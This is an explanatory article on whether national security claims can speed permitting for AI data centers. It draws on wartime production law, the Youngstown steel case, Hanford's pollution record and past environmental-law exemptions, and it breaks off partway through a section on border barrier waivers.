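# National security as a reason to fast-track AI data centers

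## What a data center needs approved, and what a security claim changes

A data center is a building or campus of computers that store, process and send data. The largest new ones train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Since 2025 the US government has argued that the country needs these sites quickly for its national security. It has used this security justification to shorten or skip ordinary review, which consists of the permits, hearings, environmental studies, rate cases and zoning votes that such a project would otherwise face. States, counties and utilities control most of these steps, which limits how much of the review a president can speed up.

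Most of the hurry to approve data centers comes from their need for electricity. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, a report for Congress (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), puts the consumption of US data centers in 2024 at 192 terawatt-hours, about 4.7 percent of the national total, and cites an Energy Department projection of 9.5 to 15.3 percent by 2030. Power plants and transmission lines typically take several years longer to build than the data centers that need them. The forecasts may be too high, since in May 2026 one investment bank expected only 50 to 60 percent of the capacity due in the next one to two years to open on time. A federal list from February 2024 includes AI among technologies "potentially significant to U.S. national security", but the listing does not exempt any building from any permit.

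### The approvals, in order

The Utah Legislature's *No single agency approves a data center* describes the approvals needed in Utah, but its title is true of the rest of the country too. The guide notes whether each agency's process includes a formal public review, and some steps have none.

A data center first needs land-use approval from the city or county. A permitting summary on LexBlog lists the usual local approvals as zoning, conditional use (permission for something the zoning code allows only case by case), building, noise, traffic and grading. Residents can speak at the hearings, and neighbors with a stake in the outcome can usually appeal to a state court. Some states also require their own environmental study under "little NEPA" laws, which copy the federal statute described below; California's is the best known.

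A data center next needs a grid connection. Utilities call it a large load, meaning a single customer that draws tens or hundreds of megawatts. The local utility or the transmission system operator studies whether the new demand would endanger supply in the few hours a year when the system is tightest, on the hottest summer afternoons and the coldest winter nights. If the engineers find a risk, the customer waits for new lines or plants. No federal standard governs these load studies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, has set rules for connecting power plants since 2003, but it was not until June 2026 that it ordered the regional grid operators under its authority to show that their rules also handle large loads properly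 or to propose new ones. Neighbors have little part in a connection study, but consumer advocates and rival customers can contest the rules and the costs before FERC or a state commission.

A developer that does not want to wait can build its own power plant. The Federal Power Act leaves states to make most decisions about where plants are built. On-site turbines still need a connection study, which the local utility does under state or local rules. The turbines also need gas. A pipeline that stays within one state normally needs that state's approval, while an interstate pipeline needs a certificate from FERC.

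Turbines and generators emit pollutants, so the Clean Air Act requires a permit before construction, under a program called New Source Review. State or local agencies issue most of these permits under plans approved by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Large emitters face stricter tests than small ones and also need an operating permit under Title V of the act, which lasts up to five years. Most data centers have so far avoided these stricter requirements because their only engines are diesel backups. Virginia had more than 660 data centers in November 2025, and the Congressional Research Service found 184 New Source Review permits associated with them, 21 pending applications, and Title V permits for only two projects. A campus that runs gas turbines around the clock is more likely to face the stricter requirements. The public can comment on draft permits for large sources and challenge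 the final ones. EPA guidance from September 2025 lets developers start some building work unrelated to emissions before they hold the air permit, according to Crowell & Moring's *EPA Hands Over AI Data Center Regulation to States and Communities*.

Water permits involve a federal agency more often than any earlier step. Putting fill into wetlands or other federally protected waters requires a permit under section 404 of the Clean Water Act, usually from the Army Corps of Engineers. The state must also certify, under section 401, that the discharge will meet water quality rules, which gives it nearly a veto. A plant that releases cooling water or stormwater needs a separate discharge permit, in most places from the state. The Corps covers many pipeline and power line crossings with general permits, which approve a class of small impacts in advance. Larger impacts need an individual permit,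 which requires public notice and which opponents can challenge in federal court.

Electricity rates determine how a utility's costs are divided among its customers. State or local regulators approve retail rates, and FERC sets the wholesale transmission charges that are passed on to retail customers. Consumer advocates and large customers take part in rate cases as parties, with lawyers and expert witnesses. The evidence on how data centers affect bills is mixed. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, cited by Lawson and colleagues, found that states with the largest data center growth generally saw prices fall between 2019 and 2025, perhaps because utilities could spread their costs over more sales. But prices rose in 2025 and 2026 in the mid-Atlantic region that includes northern Virginia, and data centers appear to be one of several causes. Modeling led by North Carolina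 State University found that data centers and cryptocurrency mining together could raise average national electricity costs by 6 to 29 percent.

Environmental review applies only where a federal agency has a decision to make. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA) requires the agency to study the effects of its decision before it acts, but does not oblige it to refuse a harmful project. *One year of Trump's "Energy Emergency" in Context and in Court* (Kranz, 2026) gives the ordinary limits as up to one year for an environmental assessment, in which the agency judges whether significant effects are likely, and up to two years for a full environmental impact statement if they are. An agency can also decide in advance that a class of actions, known as a categorical exclusion, needs no detailed review. A project in that class needs neither document.

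Federal land, federal funding and federal permits, such as the Army Corps of Engineers' permit for wetlands, commonly trigger review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). Gravel2Gavel's *A Permitting Base Checklist for Data Centers and Power Plants* lists the first two. An air permit from a state agency does not trigger review because it is not a federal decision. Congress also narrowed the law in 2023. According to Power Magazine, the amendments defined "major Federal action", limited the study to "reasonably foreseeable" effects and set page limits.

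People who object to a federal approval can sue the agency, but they must show that an actual decision injures them. Bloomberg Law's *Federal Agencies Escape Lawsuit Over West Virginia Power Plant* (2026) reports that residents who sued over a large power plant and data center lost in June 2026 because the agencies had not yet approved the federal permits. The judge held that the residents lacked standing, the legal term for a sufficient personal stake.

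### One campus, two sites

A hypothetical AI campus draws 300 megawatts from gas turbines on its own site and keeps a grid connection for backup. That size is realistic, since the Congressional Research Service lists on-site gas projects of 248 megawatts at Wyalusing, Pennsylvania, 250 in Ector County, Texas, and 360 in Abilene, Texas. At full power all year, the campus would use about 2.6 terawatt-hours, or about 1.4 percent of what all US data centers used in 2024. On-site power is still a minority choice. According to one industry database, it was planned for a quarter of future data center capacity, and only about 2 gigawatts of such supply was running by mid-2026.

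In the first of two hypothetical cases, a developer plans a campus on private land with no federal money and wants to fill a small wetland in one corner. In the second, the campus and wetland are the same, but the developer leases the land from the federal government.

| Approval | Who decides | On private land | On federal land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the land | City or county; on federal land, the agency that manages it | Zoning or conditional use, building, grading, noise and traffic permits | Lease or right-of-way from the agency; the need for local permits depends on the lease and the land's legal status |
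| Power plant site | State | Siting approval, where state law requires one | Usually the same |
| Grid connection | Utility or transmission operator | Load study, plus a generator study for the turbines | Same |
| Gas supply | State for a line within its borders, FERC for an interstate pipeline | One or the other | Same, plus a right-of-way where the line crosses federal land |
| Air | State or local air agency | New Source Review before construction, Title V to operate | Usually the same |
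| Water | Corps of Engineers and the state | Wetlands permit with state certification, discharge permit | Usually the same |
| Electricity rates | State or local regulator | Rate for the backup service | Usually the same |
| Environmental review | The federal agency with a decision to make | For the wetlands permit only | For the lease, and so for the whole campus |
| Historic preservation review | The same federal agency | For the wetlands permit only | For the whole campus |

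"Usually" hides real variation, since some federal land, including certain military bases, lies partly or wholly outside ordinary state jurisdiction.

The federal government can do little to speed up the private site. The only federal decision there concerns a corner of wetland, and a developer who redraws the plan to avoid that corner may need no federal environmental review. The project would still need the zoning vote, the air permit and the connection study, which the federal government does not control. On the federal site, the government is the landlord. It can choose the tenant, set the terms and run the environmental review itself, so a federal order to hurry can affect far more of the process.

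### Four effects of a security claim

A claim that the campus serves national security can have four legal or political effects. It can satisfy a statute's emergency clause, qualify the project for money or priority, lead a court to defer to the government, or add only political weight. Presidential orders tend not to distinguish these effects, which makes the orders look stronger than they are.

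The emergency clause has the most force. Congress has written clauses into many laws that relax the usual rules when an agency can show that a stated condition holds. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, for example, lets the Energy Department order power plants to run, or facilities to connect, in an emergency caused by a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity, equipment, or fuel or water for generation, or "other causes". Agency regulations can contain such clauses too. In April 2025 the Interior Department announced that it would use one to finish environmental assessments for favored energy projects in about 14 days and impact statements in about 28.

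The legality of these measures then depends on whether the facts fit the wording of the emergency clauses. Kranz, a Harvard environmental lawyer, argues that clauses meant for hurricanes and heat waves do not fit a shortage that has built up over years and has no obvious end. If demand from AI will keep growing, she reasons, that is a new normal. She also notes that the administration blocked wind projects while it declared an energy shortage. But the text gives the government some support, because "other causes" is broad and section 202(c) lets the energy secretary judge which remedy to use. Kranz's argument seems stronger against Interior's rule, which allows special arrangements only for actions "necessary to control the immediate" effects of an emergency. Interior used that rule to approve a coal mine expansion that will produce coal until 2039.

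A security claim has a weaker effect when it qualifies a project for money or priority, though a developer may value that more. Executive Order 14318 of July 2025 created a category of "Qualifying Projects", which according to the law firm Williams Mullen includes certain large or nationally strategic data centers and their supply chains. The order told agencies to identify categorical exclusions that might cover these projects. A Qualifying Project gets attention and perhaps a shorter review, but it still needs every permit the law requires. A bill in Congress, H.R. 5927, would go further by amending the Defense Production Act to speed up power projects that serve "critical artificial intelligence infrastructure". That 1950 law lets the president prioritize contracts, allocate materials and finance production for national defense.

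Courts are usually most willing to accept the government's judgment in place of their own on security, a practice called judicial deference. In 2020 a federal court in Washington, DC, refused to decide whether conditions at the Mexican border amounted to a national emergency. It reasoned that the statute gave judges no guidance and that any standard would require "integral policy choices". It did let other parts of the case proceed. The Supreme Court has deferred less on what an agency may do once an emergency exists. In 2023 it did not question the COVID-19 emergency, but it struck down President Biden's cancellation of student debt because a power to "waive or modify" loan rules did not extend that far. A developer can therefore expect deference on whether there is a threat, but much less on whether the statute permits the shortcut.

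States have sued over agencies' use of the 2025 energy emergency declaration to cut short reviews under the Clean Water Act, the Endangered Species Act and the historic preservation law, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Energy Emergency Executive Order*. E&E News' *Blue states urge court not to end lawsuit against Trump energy emergency* reports that the government called the harms "speculative" and argued that the states could still challenge individual permits. The government's motion to dismiss was awaiting a ruling in July 2026.

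Sometimes a security claim changes no legal test. The Energy Department can use section 202(c) without a presidential declaration, and a declaration alone does not satisfy the section, though the department's 2025 orders still cited the energy emergency. Agency staff, and perhaps a county board, can infer from such a citation what the president wants. A board member who hears that a campus serves national defense may vote differently, even though the zoning code has not changed.

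An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, and it cannot repeal a statute or a state law. It can direct how agencies use the discretion Congress has given them, but it can displace a state rule only where the Constitution or an act of Congress authorizes it. The 2020 proclamation on COVID-19, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, reflects these limits in a standard clause confining it to what is "consistent with applicable law".

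Courts enforce this limit when presidents ignore it. On January 20, 2025, President Trump issued a memorandum halting all federal approvals for wind energy projects. A federal judge ruled in December 2025 that the halt was arbitrary and contrary to law (Shoreline Area News, 2026). The Washington State Office of the Attorney General announced in June 2026 that the case had ended after an appeals court dismissed the government's appeal. The same limit prevents a president from waiving permits by memorandum.

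Agencies face the same constraint. Holland & Hart's *Permitting the AI Buildout* warns developers that the federal historic preservation council's proposal to drop its own NEPA procedures would not end preservation review for projects with a federal link. The White House has so far been cautious about overriding state law. Mondaq's *Navigating the Challenges of Data Center Growth* describes an order that asked for draft legislation to override state AI laws but told the drafters to exempt "otherwise lawful" state laws on data center infrastructure.

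### What a national emergency declaration does

The most formal security claim a president can make is a national emergency declaration under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The act does not define an emergency or require particular findings. The president sends the proclamation to Congress and publishes it in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. The declaration confers no power by itself. It lets the president use provisions in other laws, about 150 by a count that Kranz cites, but *War and National Defense* in the U.S. Code requires him to name the provisions he will rely on before using them. He must also meet each provision's own conditions.

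A national emergency declaration can activate Section 2808 of the military code, which lets the defense secretary build military projects that Congress has not authorized. Presidents have activated it three times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers*, and President Trump's first administration relied on it for the border wall.

A national emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a renewal notice in the 90 days before the anniversary. Presidents routinely renew emergencies with a one-page notice. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) counts 91 declarations up to June 2026. The oldest, on Iran, dates from November 1979 and is still in force. The energy emergency declared on January 20, 2025, which cites the power demand of "the next generation of technology," was first renewed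 on January 12, 2026.

Congress can end an emergency, but doing so has become much harder. The 1976 act let both chambers do it by concurrent resolution, which needs no presidential signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court held such legislative vetoes unconstitutional, and in 1985 Congress substituted a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Ending an emergency over the president's objection therefore takes two thirds of each chamber. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end the border emergency, and President Trump vetoed both resolutions. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) counts 16 such resolutions in the act's history, of which only one succeeded, ending the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023. The act also requires each chamber to meet every six months to consider a vote, but in practice the House and Senate treat this as optional.

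Under the U.S. Code, even a successful resolution to end an emergency does not affect "any action taken" before the emergency ends. If an agency had lawfully approved the 300-megawatt campus under an emergency power, the approval would outlast the emergency.

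## War production and its laws, 1939 to 1952

Several of the powers that officials now invoke for AI data centers date from the Second World War and the Korean War. President Franklin Roosevelt declared a "limited" national emergency in September 1939, a week after war began in Europe, and an unlimited one in May 1941. In June 1940 Congress let him require factories to put Army and Navy orders ahead of private ones, and after the attack on Pearl Harbor it extended that authority across the economy. The War Production Board, which Roosevelt created in January 1942, ran the system until late 1945.

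### Ratings, allotments and directives

Factories had more orders than they could fill, so the board had to decide which orders came first. Its basic tool was the priority rating, a code on a purchase order that showed how urgent the work was. Manufacturers had to accept rated orders and schedule them by rank. The Manhattan District (1947), the Army organization that built the atomic bomb, wrote in its official history that its project began in July 1942 with a rating of AA-3, the same as other war construction, because a higher rating would have attracted attention.

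Suppose a pump factory already had six weeks of AA-3 work when a District order with the same rating arrived. The District would have had to wait its turn. From September 26, 1942, the District could mark a critical order AAA, which outranked every other rating. The factory then had to make the District's pumps next, even if a shipyard or a refinery had ordered first. If two AAA orders conflicted, the board could issue a directive, a written instruction telling a manufacturer what to make and for whom. The board had also frozen the production schedules for some critical goods, and only a directive, not a rating, could change those. The District obtained hundreds of directives.

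A rating set an order's priority but did not increase the supply of steel. Under the Controlled Materials Plan, agencies forecast their needs for steel, copper and aluminum each quarter, and the board divided up the available supply. The District got its allotments even though its forecasts were often wrong. It also saved copper by borrowing nearly 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury, most of it for electromagnets.

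Ratings lost value as more programs obtained high ones, which the District's history calls a "gradual inflation of priorities". The project's rating rose to AA-2X in March 1943 and AA-1 in July 1944 to keep up.

General Leslie Groves, who took command of the project in September 1942, had to press for the authority to use AAA ratings. He drafted a letter granting it and took the letter to Donald Nelson, the head of the War Production Board. *Don Wilson Gets the Groves Treatment*, a blog post whose title misnames Nelson, quotes Stephane Groueff's book on the project, in which Nelson first answers "No! Absolutely not!" By Groves's own account, Nelson gave in when Groves threatened to tell the president that the board was refusing to cooperate. James B. Conant, the Harvard president who advised the project, considered the rating one of the project's turning points, according to the National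 Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *James B. Conant's Interview*. The District's history makes the stronger claim that the project could not have succeeded without its priority. The District had an interest in saying so, but Conant's view makes the claim more plausible.

### Oak Ridge and Hanford

The project also took land and electricity with little warning. Groves acted within two days of his appointment to obtain a site in Tennessee, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. In October 1942 the Army filed a declaration of taking in federal court, a procedure that gives the government title at once and leaves the final price for later. The site, which became Oak Ridge, covered about 59,000 acres and was home to about 3,000 people. Some had six weeks to leave and others only two. The government paid about $2.6 million, or less than $50 an acre. The owners' complaints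 led a House committee to hold hearings nearby in August 1943.

Tennessee had no say in the project. In 1943, an Army officer brought Governor Prentice Cooper a proclamation that closed the area to the public. Cooper tore it up, but construction continued.

In early 1943, the Army took control of more than 400,000 acres along the Columbia River at Hanford, Washington, to make plutonium. About 1,500 people had to leave, many with roughly 30 days' notice, and the Wanapum, a Native American people, lost a winter home and fishing grounds. Owners could contest the price in court, and juries often awarded more than the government's appraisers had offered.

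Oak Ridge's demand for electricity approached 300 megawatts in 1945, about the same as the hypothetical AI campus described earlier. Over a year at that level, the site would have used about 1 percent of the nation's electricity, equal to roughly a fifth of the output of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's federal utility. An Army power plant on the site supplied part of the load. Hanford drew power from federal dams on the Columbia, and the Manhattan District's list of War Production Board directives includes one for Hanford's power.

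Secrecy extended even to the chemical company DuPont, which signed a contract for plutonium work on October 3, 1942. The B Reactor Museum Association's *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* (1943) records that DuPont first learned the program's nature and aims in November. An Energy Department history, published through OSTI, the department's scientific information office, describes Groves's view that scientists had to go from the laboratory to production in record time, even if that meant being less cautious than usual. The first Hanford reactor started up in September 1944, about 11 months after construction began.

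### The later cost at Hanford

The people who ran Hanford knew it was dangerous. They studied the winds before releasing gases, and in 1943 the project set up a secret laboratory at the University of Washington to test the effects of radiation on fish. But no outside body could see the findings or order a change.

From late 1944 through 1947, Hanford released nearly 700,000 curies of iodine-131, a radioactive product of reactor fuel that collects in the human thyroid, into the air. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 released about 15 curies. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so operators could have made the fuel much safer by storing it longer before dissolving it to extract the plutonium. They shortened the wait because the Army wanted plutonium quickly. People who lived downwind learned the scale of the releases only in 1986, when the Energy Department published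 thousands of pages of old records.

The larger cleanup cost is for liquid waste. Hanford's 177 underground tanks hold about 56 million gallons of radioactive and chemical waste, and about a million gallons more have leaked into the soil. Operators also poured roughly 450 billion gallons of less concentrated liquid into the ground. The whole Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, not adjusted for inflation. Since 2019, the Energy Department's estimates of the remaining cleanup cost have ranged from about $300 billion to $677 billion, with work continuing for decades.

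Wartime hurry explains the first tanks and most of the iodine, but the greater part of the damage came from continuing to let Hanford largely police itself for 40 years after the war. Hanford made plutonium until the late 1980s, and most of the tank waste comes from the Cold War. The government could have brought in outside regulators in 1946 without delaying the bomb, but it left oversight largely to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the project, and its successors. Washington State and the EPA did not win an enforceable cleanup agreement until 1989.

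### The Defense Production Act of 1950

Much of the president's wartime authority over industry lapsed after 1945. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, President Harry Truman asked for new powers, and Congress passed the Defense Production Act that September. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023) traces the law to the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942. The act had seven parts, called titles, and four of them lasted less than three years.

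| Title | Powers in the 1950 act | Status |
|---|---|---|
| I | Priority for defense contracts, allocation of materials | In force until the act's expiry date |
| II | Requisition of materials and property | Lapsed June 30, 1953 |
| III | Loans, guarantees and purchases to expand production | In force until the act's expiry date |
| IV | Price and wage controls | Lapsed April 30, 1953 |
| V | Settlement of labor disputes | Lapsed April 30, 1953 |
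| VI | Controls on consumer and real estate credit | Lapsed June 30, 1953 |
| VII | Definitions, voluntary agreements with industry, other general provisions | In force, with a few permanent sections |

Title I of the Defense Production Act continues the War Production Board's system of ratings. The president can require a company to accept a contract and perform it before its other work when he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Current regulations use two ratings, DO and the higher DX, and both take priority over unrated orders. The company gets paid, and it can turn down a buyer who will not meet its regular prices and terms. A willful violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. If a rated order makes a company late for another customer, the act protects it from a claim for damages.

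Allocation goes further, because it lets the government decide who gets a material at all. Under the act, a president can control the distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government has no other way to meet defense needs without causing "appreciable hardship" in that market (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026).

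Title I does not replace any permit. A rating could move a transformer to the front of a factory's queue, but the data center would still need zoning approval and an air permit. The president also cannot use the act to seize the site, because the requisition power lapsed in 1953. The government would have to condemn the land under other powers and pay for it.

Congress has widened the Defense Production Act's definition of national defense to include natural disasters, terrorist attacks and other emergencies. Levin (2025), in testimony to a House committee, notes that Congress also designated energy as a strategic and critical material. Presidents have used the act for missiles, vaccines and baby formula. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the result a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention".

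The expiry date was supposed to make Congress reconsider these powers regularly. By 2023, Congress had extended the act 53 times, often for short periods. Neenan and Nicastro describe a lapse from October 1990 to August 1991, which spanned the Gulf War. Congress then backdated the renewal to the day the act had expired.

The act lapsed again on September 30, 2025. According to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add ratings to old ones, though they could arguably keep placing orders under existing rated contracts. In November 2025 Congress revived the act until January 30, 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) reports, and in December it extended the act to September 30, 2026. The latest extension was part of a stopgap spending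 law, which the Senate passed 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and which the president signed on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). The text in the Congressional Record (2026) replaces the September date with December 11, 2026, so the act was still in force as of December 5.

A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the act to September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August the Senate had no companion bill. The bill would let a president use the priority power only after a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. This may be a weak limit, because a president can declare a national emergency alone, and the energy emergency of January 2025 might already satisfy the condition.

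### The steel seizure

The most important court ruling on emergency power over industry came during the Korean War. In the spring of 1952 the steelworkers' union and the steel companies could not agree on wages, and the companies wanted to raise prices by more than federal price controllers would allow. The union called a strike for April 9. On April 8 Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills, arguing that a stoppage would endanger the troops in Korea. The companies' managers kept running the mills under government orders.

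Youngstown Sheet & Tube and other companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the court in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* held that a president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized this one. Being commander in chief did not let Truman take private property to keep a labor dispute from stopping production at home. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize property in labor disputes and decided against it.

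Title II of the Defense Production Act then allowed some seizures, subject to procedures and conditions. The government told the court that these were "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. The majority was not persuaded, so a president cannot invent a faster procedure just because the one Congress provided is slow and inconvenient.

Courts now rely less on Black's opinion than on a concurring one by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions by their relation to what Congress has done:

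- When a president acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress, his power is at its greatest, and a challenger will usually lose.
- When Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, the president works in a "zone of twilight". The outcome may depend on events and on whether Congress has let similar actions pass.
- When a president acts against the express or implied will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb". He can win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot take away.

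Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group. He also suspected that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies", because presidents would find a crisis useful.

Chief Justice Fred Vinson's dissent stressed that American soldiers were fighting and that Truman had reported the seizure to Congress at once and offered to abide by its decision. The ruling is narrower than its reputation, because each justice in the majority wrote separately and several relied heavily on Congress's refusal in 1947 to grant the power to seize industry.

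A priority rating for a data center would fall in Jackson's first group if it met the terms of Title I. An order excusing a data center's gas turbine from a Clean Air Act permit would fall in the last group, unless the act itself provided an exemption. Congress has legislated on pollution and electricity in such detail that probably few orders would fall in the middle group. Truman lost during a war, so a president who claims only that AI matters to national security has little reason to expect more latitude.

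### Wartime checks and the comparison with AI

Like the courts, Congress acted as a check. In March 1941 the Senate set up a committee under Truman, then a senator from Missouri, to investigate waste and profiteering in defense contracts. Its first budget was $15,000. It held hearings and visited plants while the work was still going on, and estimates of what it saved run to billions of dollars, though nobody can verify them. But it did not investigate the atomic bomb project. When Truman asked in June 1943 about a mysterious plant in Washington State, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told him it was part of a secret project, and Truman dropped the matter. That site would later need the most expensive cleanup.

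The Constitution also still required the government to pay just compensation. A farmer could not refuse to sell, but he could dispute the price in court. The priority system was another check, because every program had to compete for the same steel. Even the bomb project's planners recommended in 1942 that the highest rating go to the plants that would do the least harm to other urgent work. This check too was weaker for the most secret project, because the board later exempted the District from its usual inspection before purchases of machine tools.

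AI data centers lack the conditions that limited these powers during the war. As the customer, the government specified the product and paid for it, and officials who asked for more had to show what the armed forces needed. Private companies now build most AI data centers with their own or borrowed money and sell most of the computing to other businesses and consumers. The government also buys AI for defense, but a developer whose campus serves the military with a twentieth of its capacity could still claim priority for the whole campus unless someone checked how much the military used.

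The war also had a clear end, and the War Production Board closed within months of Japan's surrender. Competition with China over AI has no such endpoint, and an administration could describe it as urgent for decades. The same loose definition of defense already covers projects well beyond computing. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports funding under the act for a pipeline to carry gas from Pennsylvania to New York.

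Supporters of the comparison can fairly point out that Congress never declared war in Korea, and that it wrote the Defense Production Act partly so the country could prepare before a larger conflict. Turbines and transformers take years to deliver, so equipment ordered after a war starts could arrive too late. If AI proves as important to military power as its advocates expect, this lead time is a good reason to give priority to equipment for a specific defense need, but a much weaker reason to skip a hearing on a commercial data center campus.

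The wartime record also does not show how much time a security exemption saves today. The National Environmental Policy Act became law only in 1970, and modern federal air and water permits did not exist in 1942, so the Manhattan Project had very little environmental review to skip. It was fast because it had almost unlimited money, first claim on materials and the power to take land.

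## Environmental law and its security exceptions, 1970 to 2024

In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission lost one of the first important lawsuits under NEPA, the environmental review law that President Richard Nixon signed on January 1, 1970. The commission's staff wrote environmental reports on new nuclear plants, but its licensing boards could ignore them unless someone objected. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission*, a federal appeals court ruled that agencies had to weigh environmental effects before making decisions, and that judges could enforce this duty. Opponents of a federal project could now stop it in court, at least until the agency had finished a proper study.

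NEPA has no general exception for defense, though secrecy can have much the same effect. In 1981 the Supreme Court considered a Navy base in Hawaii that could store nuclear weapons. The court held that the Navy had to study the effects if it proposed to store weapons there, but could keep both the study and the proposal secret. Since the Navy would neither confirm nor deny that it had such a plan, no judge could check whether it had obeyed the law.

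Several pollution laws have written security exceptions. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, a president can exempt a federal agency's emissions source for a year at a time if this is in the "paramount interest of the United States", and must report each exemption to Congress. The hazardous waste law has a similar clause. President Bill Clinton used it in 1995 for an Air Force site near Groom Lake, Nevada, after former workers sued over the burning of toxic waste in open pits. His order excused the site from disclosing classified information, and he and his successors renewed it every year. These clauses cover only the government's own facilities, so a company's data center would not qualify. A 1990 amendment to the Clean Air Act applies to private plants as well. It lets a president suspend limits on hazardous air pollutants for up to two years if the control technology is unavailable and national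 security requires it. No president used this power until 2025.

### The Alaska pipeline

Oil companies found a giant field on Alaska's north coast in 1968 and planned an 800-mile pipeline to the port of Valdez. A federal judge halted the project in April 1970, partly because the Interior Department had not studied its effects as a whole. Interior published an impact statement in March 1972, and that August the same judge ruled that it met NEPA's requirements, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Wilderness Soc'y v. Morton* (1972). An appeals court stopped the pipeline again in February 1973 because the companies needed a wider strip of federal land than a 1920 leasing law allowed. The court did not decide the NEPA dispute.

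Congress could easily widen the strip, but it was harder to decide whether to end the environmental case too. The Senate split 49 to 49 on that question in July 1973, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in favor of ending the case. Both chambers had passed their bills before the Arab oil embargo began in October, although people often describe the law as a response to it. The embargo did help turn the July tie into a final Senate vote of 80 to 5.

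*Public Law 93-153* (1973) accepted the existing impact statement for the trans-Alaska pipeline and ordered officials to issue the permits "without further action" under NEPA. Courts could hear only claims that the law was invalid, or that an official had violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers the law granted. Plaintiffs had 60 days to sue. Under the text in the U.S. Code, the losing party could appeal only to the Supreme Court, which could refuse the case. Agencies could waive procedural rules whenever they thought it desirable. In return, Congress made the pipeline's owners liable for many kinds of damage without proof of fault and let officials change the permits later to protect the public interest.

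Construction began in 1974, and oil reached Valdez in the summer of 1977. The pipeline cost about $8 billion, several times the first estimate. The law almost certainly saved time, because the appeals court had not yet ruled on the impact statement and could have ordered a new one. But the earlier delay under the injunction gave geologists and engineers time to improve the design. The companies had planned to bury nearly all of the line, but government geologists warned that hot oil would thaw the frozen ground around it. The builders put more than half of the pipeline on raised supports instead, and it survived a magnitude 7.9 earthquake in 2002. The geologists and Interior's engineers may deserve more credit for this than the lawsuit does.

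Congress tried something similar for natural gas in 1976. *Transporting North Slope Gas to Market* describes the new law as a "one-time exception" meant to avoid the strife and delay of the oil pipeline. Under it, federal regulators, the president and Congress would compare three rival proposals in a single process. President Jimmy Carter chose a route in 1977 and Congress approved it, but the sponsors never built the Alaskan section, mainly because they could not finance it.

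### The Energy Mobilization Board

In July 1979, with drivers lining up for gasoline after the revolution in Iran, President Carter asked Congress for a board that could speed up many energy projects at once. He compared it to the War Production Board. The new board would choose priority projects and set deadlines for federal, state and local agencies. If an agency missed its deadline, the board could make the decision itself.

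Lawmakers argued mostly about which laws the board could set aside. A procedural waiver might shorten a comment period or combine two hearings, while a substantive waiver could let a refinery exceed a pollution limit. A House amendment would have allowed only procedural waivers, capped the program at 75 projects and made the board go to court before taking over an agency's decision. It failed 192 to 215, according to *Energy Mobilization Board I* (1979) by the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental campaign group. The Senate rejected a proposal to let the president waive any federal law that was delaying a priority project. Carter himself opposed that idea, according to the league's *Energy Mobilization Board II* (1979).

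In the Senate debate, printed in the Congressional Record, one opponent objected that the bill did not really create a board, because the chairman would decide all but one matter by himself, and that the chairman would be a political officer in or near the White House. Others feared that the bill would weaken the powers of states and towns.

By 1980, House and Senate negotiators had reached a compromise that pleased Carter. The White House's *Energy Mobilization Board Legislation* praised it for combining lawsuits that would otherwise drag on one after another, and for a "grandfather" clause to protect important projects from later changes in the law. The House voted 232 to 131 on June 27, 1980, to send the compromise back to the negotiators, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 96th Congress*, and the bill died in conference.

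Most Republicans who voted joined many Democrats to defeat the proposed board. Environmentalists objected that it could override health, safety and environmental laws at every level of government, as the League of Conservation Voters put it. That description omits a safeguard lawmakers had added by then, which gave Congress and the president a role in waiving substantive federal law. Many Republicans disliked a new federal agency with power over the states, and few wanted to give Carter a victory four months before an election. The vote is therefore weak evidence of how Congress would have treated a narrower board, and a plan limited to deadlines and combined lawsuits might have passed.

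### The border barrier

Twenty-five years later, Congress gave one official a broader waiver power than Carter had requested, though only for one type of project. A 1996 immigration law had ordered barriers on the border with Mexico, and its original waiver covered NEPA and the Endangered Species Act, according to the Congressional Research Service (2016). In May 2005 the REAL ID Act, passed as part of a war-spending bill, let the secretary of homeland security waive "all legal requirements" he thought it necessary to waive to build the barriers quickly. While the bill was pending, the Congressional Research Service looked for comparable waivers in earlier laws and found none identical.

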